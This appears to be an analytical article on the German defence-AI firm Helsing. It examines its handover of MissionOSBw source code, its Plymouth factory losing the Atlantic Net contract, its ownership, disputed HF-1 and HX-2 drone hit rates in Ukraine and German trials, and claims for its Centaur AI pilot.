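
Germany's CFSN project for uncrewed combat aircraft has been a stricter test of Helsing's idea of sovereignty than Reil's speeches. The state owns the project's core mission software, MissionOSBw. Helsing said on 4 November 2026 that it had given the armed forces' procurement office the source code for the first release, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026).

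With source code, the state's engineers can see what the program does, change it and, if the contract allows, give it to another company to develop. By handing it over, Helsing gives up much of a supplier's usual commercial hold over its customer, which counts in Reil's favour. Much of the credit belongs to the customer, though. General Michael Vetter explained in September why the German armed forces insist on their own operating system for drones. Locker and Brink (2026) interviewed him in *Souveränität heißt nicht Autarkie*, whose title, "sovereignty does not mean autarky", is his own summary.

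How much control the code gives the state depends on what came with it. A neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the millions of numbers adjusted in training, which are separate from the program that runs them. An engineer could read every line of that program and still not know which vehicles the network tends to confuse. To check "the ethics side", the state would also need the trained models, the data and a simulator to test the models in. It is unclear whether the release included any of these. The state also needs enough skilled people to keep up with later releases. Otherwise, only Helsing will understand the software the state owns.

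### Research before contracts

Reil advises governments to buy faster and to expect companies to develop weapons before anyone orders them. "We can't wait for government to give us R&D contracts," he said at the press day. Helsing's team described an older model in which companies wait for a government to define a requirement, and then one of them gets the contract. Such firms spend around 3% on research and development, while venture-funded companies spend nearer 30 to 40%. If a venture-funded company's product fails, investors bear the loss instead of taxpayers.

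A startup can spend a larger share of its budget on research than a prime contractor and still spend less money. With invented budgets, a startup that puts 35% of €500 million into research spends €175 million, while a prime contractor that puts in 3% of €10 billion spends €300 million. The argument about timing is stronger. A company that doesn't wait for a ministry's specification can have something to demonstrate when a war changes what armies need. Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* describes Helsing's private billions as putting the established groups under pressure for this reason.

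Reil also argues that building the right teams in Europe now costs "a couple of billion", but that a country that waits five to seven years "simply cannot catch up anymore". But Sam Rogerson, Helsing's chief operating officer, said the same day that long experience is not necessarily useful in AI, because current knowledge depends on the last two or three years of innovation. If so, a late starter has only those years to learn, and Helsing itself was only four years old at the time. "Cannot" is therefore too strong, though waiting would still put a country at a disadvantage, because test data and experience from Ukraine accumulate.

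The founders conclude that Europe should concentrate its money because AI research is expensive. Köhler complained that the public sector fails to pick champions and spreads its funds because each country wants its own strategy. Small firms then work separately on drone autonomy or underwater sensing until an American company with far more resources "annihilates" them. He and Reil are probably right that a dozen half-funded laboratories will lose to one that is well funded. But champions can grow complacent, which is Helsing's own complaint about the older arms companies. Helsing also accommodates the national preferences Köhler criticises, since its Resilience Factories give each country its own plant.

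In practice Helsing both works with the prime contractors and competes with them. Its electronic-warfare software runs on the Eurofighter, which they build, and its cheap drones do not compete in the cruise-missile market. But its combat jet will compete with them directly.

### The Plymouth factory

Plymouth was the first place where Helsing invested under Reil's model and the government then bought from another supplier. Helsing announced its factory there in July 2025 alongside the British finance minister, Rachel Reeves, as part of a £350 million investment. The plant was to make the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider that listens for submarines. Molinelli (2025) noted in *Helsing opens a new factory in Plymouth to produce AI-powered underwater gliders* that both the company and the government were vague about whether the Royal Navy had ordered any, although the announcement promised "hundreds"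 for NATO allies.

In October Helsing bought Blue Ocean, the startup that had helped develop the glider, according to Resilience Media's *Helsing opens its first UK 'Resilience Factory' to build maritime tech*. On 19 November 2025 Helsing (2025) announced that the 18,000-square-foot plant had opened and begun production. Calibre Defence's *Helsing opens its first UK Resilience Factory* reports that the company was offering the glider for Project CABOT, a Royal Navy plan to have a contractor own and operate submarine sensors in the Atlantic. About six months after the opening, Helsing signed a partnership with the University of Plymouth, according to the university's *University and Helsing forge new partnership to drive innovation*.

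Helsing did not win the contract. On 10 November 2026 the government announced Atlantic Net, a surveillance network for the North Atlantic, under an initial £90 million agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, a Hampshire company. Chapman (2026) reports in *UK to deter Russian undersea threats in Atlantic Net initiative* that the network should be operational from 2027. On 19 November, exactly a year after the opening, heise online reported in *Helsing geht bei Atlantic Net leer aus, verkleinert Niederlassung in Plymouth* (2026) that Helsing was shrinking its Plymouth branch.

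The model worked partly as Reil's side had described, in that Helsing took the risk and the government was free to choose another supplier. But workers in Plymouth carry some of that risk too, and a factory that shrinks when it loses one contract can't be much of a reserve for wartime. If governments want spare capacity, they will have to pay for it, which puts some of the risk back on taxpayers.

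The choice of winner is also a mild reason for caution about putting software first. Amelia Gould, who runs Helsing's maritime business, had said at the press day that the Fathom's hardware was relatively simple and of a kind already widely used commercially, and that the advantage lay in the software. But the navy was buying a complete surveillance service, and Ocean Infinity already ran a fleet of remotely controlled survey ships. Experience of operating vessels at sea may have mattered more than a better classifier of underwater sounds.

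### Failing startups and foreign shareholders

Reil told the Bloomberg summit in October 2025 that defence technology was in a bubble, that some investors would lose money and that "80% of these companies probably won't make it", as Bloomberg reported. He gave no date, so the forecast can't be checked yet, and whether a startup that sells itself to a larger firm has "made it" is partly a matter of definition. In October 2026 Resilience Media reported, from Dealroom data, that funding for European defence startups would quadruple that year to $10.5 billion. But the consolidation Reil predicted has begun. In November investors put $300 million into Onodrim, which plans to buy up smaller defence firms.

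The forecast is convenient for Reil, since a government that believes the forecast will prefer to buy from the largest startup. Helsing would also gain from most of his advice, including faster buying, concentrated funding and a preference for European suppliers, and a stock of 200,000 drones would be a very large order. His commercial interest is a reason to check his figures, especially the stock estimate, but it doesn't refute his argument, and researchers outside the industry agree with parts of it.

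Reil's own standard also applies to who owns Helsing. He said at the press day that the company had raised its first money from European investors, had made sure that more joined in later rounds and was still 80% EU-owned. Finding them took some effort, because European venture funds "didn't want to touch defence" at the start, as he recalled in October 2025. In 2026 Helsing raised a further $1.8 billion. Industriemagazin's *Helsing gegen Palantir* also puts the valuation for that round at $18 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, Helsing sold about a tenth of the company. Even if every buyer had been American, the EU share would have fallen only from 80% to 72%.

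The percentage is a crude measure of control, because board seats and veto rights can matter more than shares. American components can also give Washington a say over exports, even when all the shareholders are European. Reil has ruled out selling Helsing to another company but not a stock-market listing, although he said in July 2025 that he had no plans for one. A listing would keep Helsing independent of any single buyer, but it would make the 80% harder to guarantee, because investors anywhere could buy the shares.

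## Do Helsing's weapons perform as Reil and the company say?

Helsing promised Ukraine drones whose on-board AI would keep them useful when Russian jamming cut the pilot's link. In 2024 it agreed to supply 4,000 of the plywood HF-1, and in February 2025 it announced that it would build 6,000 more drones, this time its own HX-2. Specific claims about how often the drones hit have come mostly from the company, while Reil has spoken more broadly. In October 2025, according to Kyiv Post, he told the Bloomberg summit that within a few years Europe would lead "even over the US" in deploying real AI-enabled autonomous systems. A month later, German defence ministry officials wrote in a presentation that the drones meant for Ukraine lacked their AI functions.

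### The price of an HF-1

Bloomberg had already published criticism of Helsing's prices, software and business practices in April 2025. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, the Ukrainian officer Oleksandr Karpiuk said an HF-1 cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Terminal Autonomy, a Helsing partner, had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. Two other people connected with the drones attributed the high price to the software, which Ukrainian soldiers considered less effective than the software on much cheaper drones.

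Simon Brunjes, Helsing's land chief, answered for the company. He would not give the price but denied that it was so high, and said that Helsing's pricing met the standards of the German and Ukrainian defence ministries. He added that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost. That figure is weak evidence of how often the drones hit their targets, because destroying one expensive air-defence vehicle can make up for many misses. Reil appears not to have answered the report himself.

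Some opinion in Ukraine was favourable. Maksym Sheremet, who founded the Kyiv drone laboratory Dronarnia, told Bloomberg that Helsing's Altra software had problems but was working really well, with hits at up to 75 kilometres. Helsing said it knew of cases in which a drone had lost its video link and still hit its target, a capability the company had promised.

Karpiuk may also have become less critical. In 2026 a senior sergeant near Pokrovsk, apparently the same man although DW spells his name Oleksandr Karpyuk, said that the HF-1 had started poorly, improved after feedback and gone on to hit more than 50% of its targets in that area. At the disputed price of €16,700 and a 50% hit rate, each hit would cost €33,400. A €2,200 drone would match that cost per hit if it hit one time in fifteen. So at that price the HF-1 would be worth buying mainly for targets that cheap drones can't reach or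 almost never hit.

Helsing had delivered 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). The ministry reported in a presentation that November that about 40% of the HF-1s shipped were still in Ukraine's stores, or some 780 drones if the total had not changed. Unused drones are a poor sign in an army short of weapons, though the cause could be a lack of trained crews rather than a lack of demand. By then Helsing and its customers were converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2. The company said the contract had provided for this switch from the beginning.

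Bloomberg also complained that Helsing announced contracts too early. In April 2025 the German defence ministry had not yet committed to paying for the 6,000 HX-2s and would do so only once Helsing had met all the basic conditions. Helsing replied that several European countries were testing the drones, which doesn't really address the complaint.

### Five results for the HX-2

The dispute over the HX-2 began on 19 January 2026, when Bloomberg reported on the ministry's presentation. Helsing (2026) responded the same day with a statement citing the drone's results in military tests. WELT then published figures from a Ukrainian document, which Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises. POLITICO obtained the same figures and a fuller reply from the company. ECCI reprinted the POLITICO article as *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). Höller's *German attack drones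 pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) describes the latest evidence, which comes from trials with live warheads.

| Source | Date | Conditions | Result | Helsing's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German defence ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg, in Kyiv Post | 20 November 2025 | Frontline tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment | 25% of drones launched; AI functions missing | Did not know of the presentation; denied a high failure rate at take-off |
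| Company statement by Helsing | 19 January 2026 | Military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Hit rates at or very close to 100% | The company's own claim |
| Ukrainian document, reported by WELT, in Militarnyi | January 2026 | Frontline missions | 5 hits in 14 missions | Too few flights for reliable conclusions; lower rates are normal in combat |
| Reporters from DW | Test in March 2026, published in July | Frontline test near Pokrovsk | One failed launch, one aborted flight, then a hit on a truck | Too few frontline flights for a fundamental assessment |
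| German procurement office, in Höller | November 2026 | Live warheads at the Meppen test centre | Passed; shots and success rate undisclosed | None reported |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each is a share of something different. The 25% is the share of drones that got into the air. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, which are unrelated to the AI. The published accounts omit how many launches the regiment attempted, so the 25% could be one drone in four or 25 in a hundred.

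The Ukrainian document concerns whole missions. Most of the losses had technical causes, including unstable video, limited ability to find targets and inflexible sensors. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* adds that the camera was fixed in place and had no zoom, so pilots had to fly the drones dangerously close to a target to identify it, and lost drones doing so. The two rates may describe different batches, and the 14 missions may already include failed launches, so it would be wrong to multiply the rates and conclude that only 9% of HX-2s hit anything.

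On a test range, the army chooses the day and knows roughly where the target is. Helsing did not say in its statement how much jamming the drones faced in its three test countries. This matters because Russian electronic warfare reportedly caused 75% of Ukrainian drone losses, according to a briefing for the British parliament cited by Defence24. The November trials were narrower still, covering only the last stretch of the attack, from the approach to the explosion. Photographs show an HX-2 just before it struck a tank.

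DW's visit is only an anecdote, but it shows how much a success rate depends on which attempts are counted. The motor failed at the first launch attempt. At the second, the drone took off, but the sky had clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew gave up. On the next deployment, with no reporter present, the crew hit a truck and had a video to prove it. If that last drone launched on the first try, the crew scored one hit from three launch attempts (33%), two flights (50%) or one completed attack (100%), and could truthfully report any of these as its success rate.

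Tobias Pflüger, writing for the German anti-militarist group IMI, quotes another WELT figure, that about 40% of one Ukrainian unit's missions ended in "hits or near misses". Again, it is unclear which of Helsing's drones the unit was flying.

### How much can 14 missions show?

Five hits in 14 missions is 36%, but with so few missions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 16 to 61% (the 95% Wilson interval). Helsing is right that this range is too wide to judge how good the drone is. A rate of 16% would be dreadful, while 61% would be better than Karpyuk's figure for the HF-1.

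But the sample is large enough to rule out a hit rate at the front close to the one on the test range. If the HX-2 hit nine times in ten at the front, the chance of five or fewer hits in 14 missions would be about one in 800,000. This assumes that every mission had the same independent chance of success. A bad batch of drones would break that assumption, but it would also be a problem with the weapon.

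Both models were supposed to have three AI functions: midcourse guidance, which steers the drone on its way; visual target acquisition, which finds a target in the camera image; and terminal guidance, which steers the final approach. According to the ministry's presentation, the drones lacked the components for all three. If so, the early failures are poor evidence about how well Helsing's AI works, but much stronger evidence that Helsing was late in delivering what it had advertised. Three of Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators, which is the problem the AI was meant to solve.

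The ministry's spokeswoman said its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Company representatives and defence officials also argued that the Ukrainian figures came from an earlier configuration, which later upgrades would improve. DW's visit gives this some support, since the HX-2 could by then find targets itself. But the trouble with clouds suggests that navigation still depended on good visibility, and jamming remained a problem.

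Helsing also cites Ukrainian demand as evidence. It said in January that more than six units wanted the HX-2, that the unit which had tested it requested over 1,000 more, and that the army had approved the drone for frontline use. These requests are some evidence that the drone works, because soldiers have little reason to ask for a useless weapon. But Germany pays for the drones, so a unit can ask for a thousand without giving up anything else.

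The company also said it was delivering "several hundred drones per month", but told POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front. Both can be true, because the deliveries may have included HF-1s (Germany sent 600 in January) and new drones waiting for crews. DW reported in July that Helsing, well over a year after announcing the 6,000, still considered the number of frontline flights too small for a verdict. Helsing did not answer DW's question about the current hit rate.

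### Germany's order

The Bundestag's budget committee approved the HX-2 anyway, releasing about €270 million on 25 February 2026 for some 4,300 of the drones, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. It released the same sum for 2,200 larger Virtus drones from Stark, a rival startup. Both are for the German brigade in Lithuania. Two officials told POLITICO that the ministry was taking the Ukrainian data into account in its own assessment.

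The committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required a new vote for any purchases beyond that, Table.Media reports in *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Without the cap, options in Helsing's contract would have allowed it to grow to €1.46 billion, according to Resilience Media. The contracts also oblige the manufacturers to keep upgrading the drones.

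The army may buy series-produced drones only after the model has passed its full qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for those tests. The planned purchase of 4,300 drones therefore still depends on the HX-2 qualifying, though the tender POLITICO saw provided for 15% of the money, about €40 million, to be paid in advance.

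The trial in November was one step towards qualification. Stark's drone had passed the same stage at the end of August, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). Wiegold (2026), in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*, explains that the ministry is buying, testing and training at the same time. The drones count legally as munitions, so they need no certification as aircraft, and their development isn't finished. Buying a product that is still being developed would normally be a scandal in German procurement, but the ministry is doing so on purpose because it thinks it has enough money but not enough time. The troops had begun tactical trials by 24 November, as Wiegold reports in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (2026).

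This seems a sensible way to buy a weapon with a mixed record. The ministry has also hired Rheinmetall as a third supplier, partly in case one of the three never reaches series production, according to DefenseMirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. However, a drone that passes qualification may still perform poorly at the front. The German drones may also differ from those Ukraine received. Helsing would not tell POLITICO whether they do, citing confidentiality clauses.

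The €270 million order for 4,300 drones works out at about €62,000 each, at least twice the $30,000 that Helsing's drone was expected to cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because Helsing says the price also covers warheads, software, ground equipment and support, and the order includes simulators. But an army can't use the drone without most of these things. At €62,000 each, the stockpile of 200,000 drones that Helsing's staff proposed would cost €12.4 billion, although an order of that size should bring the price down. If only 36% of the drones hit, each hit would cost around €170,000, which is cheap for destroying a tank but expensive for destroying a truck.

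### Centaur against human pilots

Reil's boldest claim about performance is that Centaur, Helsing's AI pilot, has passed human level in air combat beyond visual range. In such a fight, pilots track each other on radar and fire missiles from tens of kilometres away. A pilot who fires too early gives the enemy time to escape the missile, and one who waits too long may be hit first.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because nobody has to specify the right moment to fire. The program flies a simulated fight and gets a score at the end, for example a reward for shooting down the enemy and a penalty for being shot down. It learns the timing over many fights, which a computer can run far faster than real aircraft can fly.

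Helsing now also generates the training environments with AI. Its technology chief, Robert Fink, said in *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026) that users enter the terrain, time of day and visibility they want, so the simulation no longer depends on real recordings of landscapes, weather or enemy aircraft. He said this cuts decades of training to minutes or hours. Centaur could, however, learn tactics that work only against the simulator's version of an enemy missile, which is the "reality gap" discussed in Reil's 2002 paper on walkers.

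The best public test of that gap took place in May and June 2025, when Helsing worked with Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter and owns shares in Helsing. Centaur flew a Gripen E, with a safety pilot on board, in beyond-visual-range engagements against an older Gripen D flown by a human. The flights showed that software trained in simulation could handle a real fighter in a realistic engagement, which is a considerable achievement, but there were too few of them to establish whether it fought better than the human.

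In September 2026 Helsing staged simulated fights in Munich for Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. Centaur flew a simulated version of the company's CA-1 Europa combat jet against a former Mexican air force pilot and a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot. Both lost several times. Rhein-Zeitung's *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten* (2026) also reports the minister's visit.

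This gives limited support to Reil's claim. Centaur can beat experienced pilots in Helsing's simulator, so it is plausible that it has "passed human level" there, but this is unproven in the air. Centaur had trained in simulation, the company chose the occasion, and two retired pilots are a small sample. A fairer test would use serving fighter crews, an independent simulator and a published number of fights, with the same radar and missiles on both sides.

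Air combat may not be the CA-1's main role. *Helsing und Hensoldt machen Fortschritte bei CA-1*, an aero.de report from July 2026, describes it as a ground-attack jet with a missile-warning system from the German sensor company Hensoldt. For ground attack, the software's ability to find the right target and help the jet survive ground-based defences matters more than its skill in air combat.

The aircraft itself has yet to fly. Engineers at Grob, the Bavarian aircraft manufacturer Helsing took over in 2025, are developing the 11-metre, four-tonne jet. Its first flight is planned for 2027 and operations for 2029. That would be very fast, given that Helsing's HX-2 drone, which weighs less than one three-hundredth as much, had still not finished its German qualification almost two years after Helsing announced it.

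### Contacts and undisclosed results

Critics also object to Helsing's connections. Pflüger points to Scherf's past in the defence ministry and to the company's communications chief, Johannes Boie, who used to edit *Bild*, Germany's best-selling tabloid. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* noted that Helsing came off very well in a *Bild* report on secret drone tests, in which a Stark drone reportedly missed its target several times.

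These connections are real, but they don't show that anyone did Helsing an improper favour. Scherf left the ministry in 2016, five years before Helsing was founded and ten before the order. Stark has hired a former member of parliament, Johannes Arlt, and its first contract was worth the same as Helsing's, with a higher ceiling. *Bild* was also not the only paper to report problems with Stark's drone, as the *Financial Times* reported problems in British tests. Helsing's published replies address its drones but not these connections.

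The complaint about undisclosed test data is stronger. To support its claim of near-perfect hit rates, Helsing cites articles in the *Financial Times* and *Handelsblatt* and says that written test reports exist, but it doesn't say how many shots were fired. The German procurement office published only that the HX-2 had passed in November. The contract documents that reached the press had the number of drones blacked out.

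Helsing says that it welcomes scrutiny but won't tolerate misleading reporting, and it cites confidentiality when asked about particular customers' drones. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed results under jamming would help Russia choose its countermeasures. But Helsing already treats hit rates as safe to publish, since it has published one of nearly 100%, and the number of attempts behind that figure would reveal little more. Members of the budget committee could ask for the rest in closed session, including the failed launches and the jamming conditions, before they vote on spending beyond the first billion.
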